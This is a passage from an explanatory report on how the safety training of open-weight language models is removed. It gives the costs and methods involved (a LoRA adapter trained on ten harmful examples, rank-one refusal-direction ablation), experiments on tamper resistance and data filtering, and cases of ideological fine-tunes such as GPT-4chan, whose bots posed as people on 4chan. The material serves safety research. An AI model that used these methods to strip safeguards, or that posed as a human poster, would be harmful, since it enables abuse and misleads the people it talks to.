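Even a weakened model can help a criminal. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers used a stripped model to write basic code for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They then used a more capable model that still had its safeguards to improve the code.

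The source model's ability is probably the more important limit. Removing refusals adds no knowledge or skill, so a stripped model can do roughly what its source could have done without refusing. As developers release stronger open-weight models, the same compliance rate means more serious help with harmful requests.

### GLM-5.3

One such release was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined how well the model builds exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of software flaws. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders because of its skill at building exploits.

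GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on two tests reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). One test used known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The other, harder test required taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%. Differences this small could easily be chance.

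GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero on the harder test, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic interprets the change as crossing a threshold. Four successes are limited evidence for this, but a longer trial supports it. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. All of this took place on isolated machines.

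Fasano and colleagues also report that attackers using simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is more than most hobbyists would spend on one model but trivial for a criminal group.

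The range of 64% to 100% is not directly comparable with the compliance rates of models found on hubs, because it describes simple techniques in general and the tests cover only cyberattacks. It also cannot be combined with the exploit scores to estimate how often a stripped copy would produce a working attack, because the two sets of tests measure different things. A model may agree to every request for an exploit and still fail at most of them, as GLM-5.3 did in both benchmarks.

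Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The comparison has independent support, at least on ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues quote this finding, which CAISI had published twelve days earlier.

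CAISI (2026) had also tested the predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer and found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. This is consistent with both models scoring zero in Anthropic's harder test. CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed the model to help develop exploits. Users who wanted that kind of help therefore had less reason to look for a version of Zhipu AI's model with its safety training removed.

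## Experiments on how easily safety training is undone

In the laboratory, researchers can run the same tests on a model before and after removing its safety training, and record how much the removal cost.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

The first experiments used models that nobody would choose today, but later work has mostly confirmed the results. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and allowed customers to fine-tune, and a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which anyone could download. The team trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers, then tested it on 330 other requests covering eleven types of use that Meta and OpenAI forbid. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the team counted the share that scored 5. This measure is stricter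 than a compliance rate because mild or partial answers don't count.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples raised the share of its responses given the highest harmfulness score from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. For Llama 2, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. Going from fifty to a hundred made little difference to either model. The models had largely stopped refusing. They had not simply memorised a few answers, because the test requests were different from the training requests. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not block the examples, and the researchers told the company about this before publishing.

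That same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported a similar result for a model ten times as large. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and Meta had put a lot of work into its safety training. The researchers trained an adapter for it on one rented graphics processor. They spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples.

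The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5. A person read the altered model's responses to catch any refusals that an automatic search for typical phrases had missed. On an older public set of 520 requests, the altered model also refused 5. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on a broad test of knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense reasoning, so the team found no sign of lost ability. The effect also spread to copyright, a subject the training examples had left out, where the altered model refused only about a dozen of 103 requests.

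Costs then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, removing it from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The earlier $200 is not quite comparable because it included the cost of training examples, but both sums are too small to be much of a deterrent. But Vonk gives a far higher figure of $1,200 for GLM-5.3 in 2026, presumably because the model is much larger.

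### Why so little training is enough

Ten examples can undo most of a model's safety training, even though developers use thousands or even millions of examples in that training, according to Qi and colleagues. This is possible because safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing what it learned earlier. Anyone who wants to reverse the training only has to make the model more likely to comply than to decline, and it can already do both. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes relatively superficial changes to the model.

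Research on models' internals made this explanation more precise. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results as lists of thousands of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further a point lies along the direction for humour, for example, the more humorous the model's output tends to be.

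Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model that had previously listed the health benefits of yoga refused to do so on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

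Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga example, so the direction itself must be driving refusal. Suppression alone could not have shown this, because it might have stopped refusals merely by damaging something that refusal needs.

Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights permanently suppresses refusals. The edit to each matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a change can have. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

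The researchers also tested whether the edit affected the models' other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. But all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on a test of truthfulness. Some loss was to be expected, because that test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer is often close to a refusal.

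The edit's effect varied with the model and the prompt. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 4.4% when Meta's standard safety instructions came before each request, and with 62.9% when they did not. Edited Qwen models complied with roughly 75% to 84% either way. Meta's instructions offer little protection, since anyone who runs the model privately can leave them out, but the result does show that refusal does not depend on that one direction alone.

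Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and said they did not know what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a separate direction for each of eleven types of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is unclear. The safety-related directions resemble one another. Strengthening or weakening any of the eleven has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, but removing one leaves other components in place. This may partly explain why "abliterated" models from hubs still refuse some requests.

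*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a model's internal direction for harmfulness from its direction for refusal. They found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model's internal signal that the request is harmful remains. A model that complies may therefore still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though that distinction no longer leads it to refuse.

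### Safety lost by accident

People who fine-tune a model may also weaken its refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same two models on popular public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses that received the top harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama 2's share rose from less than 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the collection.

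These losses were much smaller than those caused by deliberate training, and they varied by topic. The models became more likely to answer requests about malicious software, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than other harmful requests. Mixing examples of refusals into the harmless training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

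Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, studied a different kind of safety, namely whether a model writes abusive text about groups of people. They gave 28 models 2,400 opening passages or prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and counted toxic responses with an automatic classifier. They trained an adapter for each of six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on one collection of harmless instructions and compared the results. Microsoft had not released the base versions of its Phi models.

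| Model | Toxic responses, base model | After the developer's tuning | After further harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six. Both Gemma models had been among the least toxic, and they lost the most.

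Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. The first is that further training erases the developer's work, so the model drifts back to its base model's behaviour. The second is that the model learns new behaviour from the new data, so different models trained on the same data should end up alike. Their figures slightly favour the second explanation, though six models and one dataset are not enough to settle the question. Gemma 2B ended up well above its base model, which forgetting alone can't explain. The six models also started between 0.6% and 6.3% but finished in a narrower range, between 5.8% and 8.8%.

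The team then tested twelve fine-tunes that other people had shared on Hugging Face, two for each of the six models. Their toxicity was hard to predict from their labels. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 produced toxic text 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the original. But an "abliterated" version of Gemma 2 went only from 0.6% to 0.8%, while a Phi-3 fine-tune with no such label went from 3.5% to 10.0%. On the most provocative prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for Chinese was more toxic than the original, and one adapted for German was less toxic.

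The Gemma result is less surprising than it looks because abusive language and refusal are different behaviours. There is no particular reason to expect a model that stops refusing requests to start insulting people. These figures therefore can't show how many of the twelve models had stopped refusing requests.

None of the people who shared the twelve models had published safety tests of them, so users had no way of knowing whether they were safe. Even a clean test result would not prove that a stranger's adapter is safe, because an adapter can have hidden behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal.

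### The safety gap

How much a lost refusal matters depends on what the model could do all along. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure the two together. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a subject such as biology that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons. The compliance rate is the share of requests the model complies with in a separate set of openly dangerous ones. The safety gap is the difference between the product of accuracy and the compliance rate before and after someone removes the safeguards.

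Suppose a model's accuracy on the knowledge questions stays at 85% while its compliance with dangerous requests rises from 5% to 95%. Its effective capability then rises from 0.04 to 0.81, a safety gap of 0.77.

The team measured Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with less than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy in biology rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest Llama to around 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy. As a result, the effective capability of the altered models grew with size while that of most originals stayed below 0.05, so the safety gap was widest in the largest models. Qwen models followed the same pattern.

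This is an argument against judging an open-weight model only by the version its developer releases. In that version, the largest Llama looks about as safe as the smallest, because it knows more but also refuses more. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The measure is crude, so the comparison between model sizes is more trustworthy than any single value. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25, which overstates what small models can do. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model can explain in its own words what it can pick out from a list. The researchers acknowledge that their figure is a stand-in, since a real test would need expert answers to dangerous questions, and publishing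 those would be risky.

Dombrowski and colleagues also compared how much fine-tuning and refusal-direction removal, the two main ways of removing safeguards, reduce a model's ability. Llama models fine-tuned on a few dozen harmful examples scored worse on harmless trivia questions graded by an AI judge, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal-direction removal caused almost no loss. The multiple-choice scores did not show this difference. Lermen and colleagues, who found no loss of ability in Llama 2, used multiple-choice tests, so they may have missed a loss. The finding suggests that the shift from fine-tuning to refusal-direction removal has probably made the typical shared model without safeguards better at ordinary tasks as well as cheaper to produce.

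### Twenty-one models under deliberate attack

Most of the experiments so far tried one or two methods on a few models, so another model, or another form of safety training, might have resisted tampering. In *TamperBench*, presented at a data-mining conference in August 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine types of tampering. Several of the researchers work at FAR.AI, so the study is not a fully independent check on the safety-gap results, but the models and measurements are mostly different.

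For each combination of model and method, the team ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the worst results come partly from broken models, which may agree to every request but be of little use to anyone. When the team dropped the limit, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

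An automatic judge then scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. All 21 models scored at least 0.74. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

The choice of method made little difference, so an attacker gains little from knowing the latest research. The six methods that trained on harmful material scored between 0.76 and 0.84 when averaged across all the models, and an ordinary LoRA adapter scored 0.81. Larger size didn't protect models either. In a smaller set of trials, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93 with an adapter, while the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83.

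Hossain and colleagues also tested whether the training that turns a base model into a chat model makes it more resistant to tampering. It seemed to help slightly in the Qwen 3 family, where the chat version with 4 billion weights had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions ended up more harmful than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers. The chat version of Mistral 7B already scored 0.64 before any tampering.

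### Training models to resist tampering

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. In many of them, the developer simulates an attack on the model during safety training, sees which refusals it destroys, and adjusts the weights so that those refusals would survive it. If this worked well enough, removing the safeguards would cost about as much as training a new model, so few people would try.

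Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps, or rounds of adjustment to the weights, that a safeguard survives. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama 2 took five steps. Developers of new safeguards have often reported that theirs withstood thousands or tens of thousands. But when other researchers attacked the same safeguards, none lasted more than several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. One reason is that a safeguard may hold only against the attacks its developers prepared for. Dombrowski and colleagues point to earlier work in which small changes to an attack's settings defeated safeguards meant to resist tampering.

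Five of the 21 models in *TamperBench* were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened in various ways and published. The best known method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five. But even before any attack, the hardened model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, so developers are unlikely to accept it in a model they want people to use.

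The team then applied seven hardening methods to three models and attacked the hardened models. Four methods made almost no difference to the two chat models. Two others reduced the Llama models' scores on the general test to below 10%, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score of one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower the scores of the other two models.

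Some methods did better against a deliberately weak attack, with no more than 64 training steps and data that was 98% harmless. Booster, a method the team had tuned for this purpose, cut one Qwen model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 and a Llama model's from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, the same hardened models all scored at least 0.82.

Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth having to prevent accidental loss of safety training, although it was designed to stop deliberate removal. The weak attack resembles fine-tuning a model in good faith on data that contains a little harmful material, so a safeguard that survives it would reduce accidental losses like those that Qi and colleagues measured. It would not stop a person who wants the refusals gone, because that person can train for longer.

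### Leaving the knowledge out

A more radical approach is to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried this for biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one of them on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using keywords and, in some versions, a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

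O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To test whether the models could relearn the removed material, they fine-tuned them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this fine-tuning, which the researchers put at more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

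An attacker will find it harder to give a model knowledge it lacks than to stop it refusing. Refusal is close to a single habit, so training a model to comply with some kinds of request can make it comply with others. Lermen and colleagues' model stopped refusing most copyright requests without seeing any in training. Knowledge of a technical field consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach a model the others. The attacker therefore has to find text that covers the field and train the model on a lot of it. They also have to know enough to choose the right text, which rules out many of the people who would most need the model's help.

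Some developers train a model on everything and then try to make it forget the dangerous parts. This has proved much less durable than leaving those parts out from the start, because the later training tends to cover up the knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. A little more training can remove this wrapper and expose the dangerous knowledge, unless the model never learned it.

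O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. They tried to prevent this by adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, which complemented the filtering. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing information.

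The results also call for some caution because the experiment was small. The attack used about 0.05% as much text as the 550 billion tokens the models were trained on, and a determined group could use more. The models were weak by the standards of 2025, and more so by those of 2026. A stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the general biology it has learned.

The largest limit of filtering is probably that it works for only some harms. It suits subjects where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few ordinary users would miss it. Fraudulent emails, propaganda and sexual role-play require only ordinary knowledge of language and people, which no developer could filter out of the training text and still have a useful model. Most of what people ask of models with their safety training removed is of this kind, and the only safeguard against it in a model's weights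 is the trained tendency to refuse.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what an attacker would gain by removing the model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing that could train an existing model much further but could not build such a model from scratch.

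OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up. OpenAI's newest safety training could therefore also be removed, at least with OpenAI's own methods. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, using expert material and, for biology, a web browser.

The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it stopped refusing requests and partly because it became more skilled. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in cybersecurity and on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the altered model did about as well as o3 on average.

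OpenAI used o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reports that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss had not reached that level in either field. The company published the gpt-oss weights.

The other argument for release was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version was usually the best of the open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not altered the others in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model, but it tested a far stronger attack than other developers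 had reported at the time. The conclusion applies only to the models of mid-2025, and the tests did not measure what an attacker could get from a later release such as GLM-5.3.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and cut several biology-related collections by about half. To test whether the cut had helped, the researchers removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training text had not had the same cut. The two models did about equally well in biology, so halving those collections seems to have made no real difference.

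This is compatible with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed almost everything on the subject that their filters could find. A model that sees a fact fifty times instead of a hundred will probably still learn it. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also less controlled than theirs, because the two models differ in other ways that could hide a small effect. But it suggests that a developer who wants a model to stay ignorant of a subject has to remove nearly all of the material on it before training begins.

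## Models fine-tuned to speak for an ideology

Someone who fine-tunes a model for a political or religious cause usually wants it to sound like the cause's supporters or argue from their side.

Fine-tuning a model to speak for an ideology can change it in three ways, which accounts of such models often conflate. The model can learn the vocabulary, tone and habits of a group of writers. It can change the opinions it states, so that it answers a direct question about immigration or a war differently. It can also stop refusing requests it previously refused. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a model may write a convincing fascist speech for a novel and still condemn fascism when asked about it directly.

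The three changes also need different tests. Researchers can test style by checking whether readers confuse the model's text with the group's own. To test opinions, they have to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, in several wordings, because small changes in wording can alter its answers. To test refusals, they compare compliance rates. Each test needs a comparison with the unaltered model, which most published cases lack.

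Base models have no safety training, so hateful output from a fine-tuned base model is not evidence that anyone removed its safeguards.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, released a video about a model called GPT-4chan. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a base model from EleutherAI, on old posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Many of the board's users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Kilcher then ran bots on the board, where they posed as people. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours.

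Many users were confused at first. They realised it was a bot mainly because of how often it posted, which suggests that the model had learned the board's style fairly well. This was an easy test, though, and Kilcher conceded that the posts were somewhat incoherent. He also argued that bots and foul language were normal on the board anyway.

The model also produced hateful text from harmless prompts. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) quotes a graduate student who entered ordinary tweets into the model's public demo. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. The student made only four attempts, and three produced hateful text. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-4chan and GPT-J on the same political questions, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning changed the opinions the model expressed or only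 its style. GPT-J had never had safety training, so fine-tuning did not remove any refusals.

Kilcher claimed that training on 4chan had made the model "more truthful", as Mellor (2022) reported in Fortune. His evidence was that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, all three models did worse than random guessing, because the wrong answers are ones that people often give and models have learned them. A model that loses some of what it learned and answers more randomly will therefore score higher. The Gradient points out that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have improved the result even more. On the written version, an answer counts as truthful if it contains nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. Kilcher acknowledged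 that the result might reflect flaws in the test.

### How Hugging Face restricted it

Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face after telling the company. At the time, the site had no way to restrict access to a model. According to Gorwa and Veale, it also had no content policy that covered the case and none of the specialist moderation staff that social media companies employ.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the company's first decision in *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's page. He called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay if its description and the video warned clearly about its problems, and if Hugging Face switched off the feature that let visitors try it in their browsers. He thought researchers could learn from a model trained on such data, and cited the TruthfulQA result as an example.

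Other users objected that the main danger came from the downloadable weights, which anyone could use to generate thousands of hateful posts. Hugging Face quickly released a gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon afterwards blocked access altogether. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several posted copies elsewhere.

Those copies were still circulating a year later. In *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Koblentz-Stenzler (2024) reports that a research team monitoring far-right forums from April to July 2023 found users widely sharing GPT-4chan. The block kept casual visitors to Hugging Face from getting the model, but it came too late to stop the people most likely to want it for propaganda. A later project applied the same idea to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that model's page offers access only to verified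 researchers, institutions and safety teams.

Critics objected to the bots at least as much as to the model. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued that no ethics board would have approved an experiment on forum users who had not agreed to take part, many of them probably teenagers. Kilcher repeatedly asked for a concrete example of harm that GPT-J or a list of swear words could not also have caused, and nobody documented one. But The Gradient argues that a ready-made model saves work for anyone who wants to build such a bot, even if they could have built one without it.

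### The chatbots that followed the LLaMA leak

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone posted a download link on 4chan. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) reports that users then exchanged instructions for running the model and, within two weeks of the leak, were posting conversations in which altered versions produced claims that Jews control the flow of information and seek world domination. Users also made characters that mocked groups they disliked, including a caricature of a young left-wing activist.

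The evidence consists mostly of screenshots, and Siegel notes that nobody knows what training, if any, the models in them had received. Users made some of the characters with Character.AI, a commercial website where customers create a character by describing it, without changing the model's weights. Siegel also reports claims by 4chan users that they had bypassed LLaMA's built-in safety features. These claims are doubtful, because the leaked models were base models and had no safety training to bypass. They would have produced antisemitic text given only a suitable opening passage.

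The episode shows that people on 4chan wanted such chatbots and could run a leaked model at home. It is unknown whether they changed any model's opinions, though Koblentz-Stenzler reports that some users knew how to fine-tune models and explained the process to others.

Koblentz-Stenzler also describes the belief behind much of this activity, which adherents call "Tay's Law". Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on social media. In 2016, 4chan users flooded it with offensive messages until it denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Many on the far right concluded that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless its developers prevent it. On this view, a fine-tune that makes a model racist only reveals racism that was already there. Tay is poor evidence for this, because the users who later drew that conclusion had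 themselves fed it the offensive messages.

### Hitler chatbots

HitlerGPT is the only openly ideological adapter for which researchers have published a compliance rate. Lin and colleagues found it on GitHub among 229 open-source applications that use uncensored models. Its developers used Hitler's speeches, books and letters to train a LoRA adapter for Pythia, an EleutherAI base model with only 410 million weights. They describe it as a toy and say they do not support Nazism.

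Lin and colleagues sent HitlerGPT 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred. It answered 181 (94.27%) without a recognised refusal. By the same measure, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small hosted OpenAI model, answered 7, and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights answered 8. GPT-4o rated HitlerGPT's responses 3.86 out of 5 for harmfulness, against 1.07 and 1.30 for the other two.

These numbers are very weak evidence about the adapter's effect. The other two models had safety training and Pythia did not, which is why Lin and colleagues had already classed plain Pythia as uncensored. It would probably have answered nearly all of the prompts too, but they did not test it. They also counted nonsense as an answer, and a model of this size often writes it. They say they wanted to assess how well HitlerGPT writes in Hitler's style, but they measured only refusals and harmfulness. A sample that the developers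 published has the rhythm of a political speech but makes almost no sense.

FuehrerLLM sounds more serious, but there is less evidence that it works. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (June 2026) summarises a February LinkedIn post by Sarah Womer, an analyst who studies extremists' use of the internet. Womer had found a project to build a language model dedicated to Nazi ideology, along with a game, possibly funded by cryptocurrency. The project sought recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. Small Wars Journal calls it early-stage and reproduces a screenshot of an X account that claims to be automated by "FuehrerAI", though the account could be running on any model or on none. No published test shows a working FuehrerLLM, and it is unclear from the plans whether its makers have trained anything.

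Other Hitler chatbots are easier to find, but it is also unclear whether they were fine-tuned. The Middle East Media Research Institute, a monitoring group in Washington, described several in late 2025, with names such as "Fuhrer AI". The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025) reports that their makers programmed them to speak like Hitler and promote genocidal ideas. "Programmed" could mean fine-tuning, but it could equally mean writing a paragraph of instructions that the user doesn't see.

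Hidden instructions explain the views expressed by chatbots on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, better than fine-tuning does. In 2024 Gab launched AI characters, one of which played Hitler. That year users got the site's default chatbot, Arya, to reveal its instructions, which told it to treat accounts of the Holocaust as exaggerated and the 2020 US election as rigged. The views Arya expressed therefore came at least partly from a prompt. Gab may also have fine-tuned the underlying models, but no public evidence shows this, so it would be wrong to count the characters as ideological fine-tunes.

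A political movement can do a lot with prompts alone. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, has a tool called Alternita for writing provocative social media posts. It runs on commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026). Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom, found that the party was already using it for the accounts of Alice Weidel, its co-leader. Those companies can cut off the party's access, but until they do, it doesn't need to train a model.

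### Removing Chinese censorship

The most prominent political fine-tune is R1-1776, which Perplexity, an American AI search company, published in February 2025. Many people welcomed it. It is an altered version of R1, which DeepSeek had released in January. R1 avoided many subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or answered with the government's position. Perplexity named its version after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

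Perplexity said it had fine-tuned R1 to answer questions about some 300 censored topics that human experts had identified. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and reported that the model answered these questions and that its reasoning was as good as before.

R1-1776 lost a particular set of refusals, and its stated opinions also changed where R1 had repeated the government's line. Lin and colleagues include it in their census of uncensored models, where it has the second-most "likes" (2,167), although Perplexity did not set out to make a model that helps with crime.

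The case for calling this a restoration is strongest on matters of fact. The killings in 1989 happened, and R1's training data included accounts of them. An answer that describes them can be checked against evidence that does not depend on anyone's politics. R1 refused to discuss them because of one state's rules, which most people outside China never accepted. Fine-tuning that removes the refusals gives users information and lets them decide what to think of it.

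The argument is weaker for questions such as whether Taiwan should be independent. A model's answer to such a question depends on its training data and on which replies its trainers preferred, so there is no uncensored original to restore. Perplexity chose the people who judged the answers, the standard for a good answer and the topics, which covered only one government's taboos. A critic in Beijing could fairly say that an American company had replaced Chinese values with American ones on these questions, and could cite the model's name, R1 1776, which refers to the year of American independence.

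Both descriptions can be true of the same model, so it makes more sense to judge such an edit answer by answer. The edit makes the model more open when it now reports a documented event that the original withheld, but changes its politics when it now advocates a position on a disputed question. The same test applies to Tay's Law, whose believers also say they are removing censorship. Andrew Torba, Gab's founder, wrote that an unrestricted AI "starts talking about taboo truths". Holocaust denial is false, so a fine-tune that produces it has not restored a suppressed truth.

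The edit was also less durable than it first appeared. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for subjects that models avoid. They could not bring out the censorship in a smaller version of R1-1776, with 70 billion weights. But when they tested a compressed copy of it, some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back. This suggests that the fine-tuning had covered up the old behaviour without fully erasing it. People who download compressed copies may therefore get a model that is more censored than advertised.

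### Experiments on political fine-tuning

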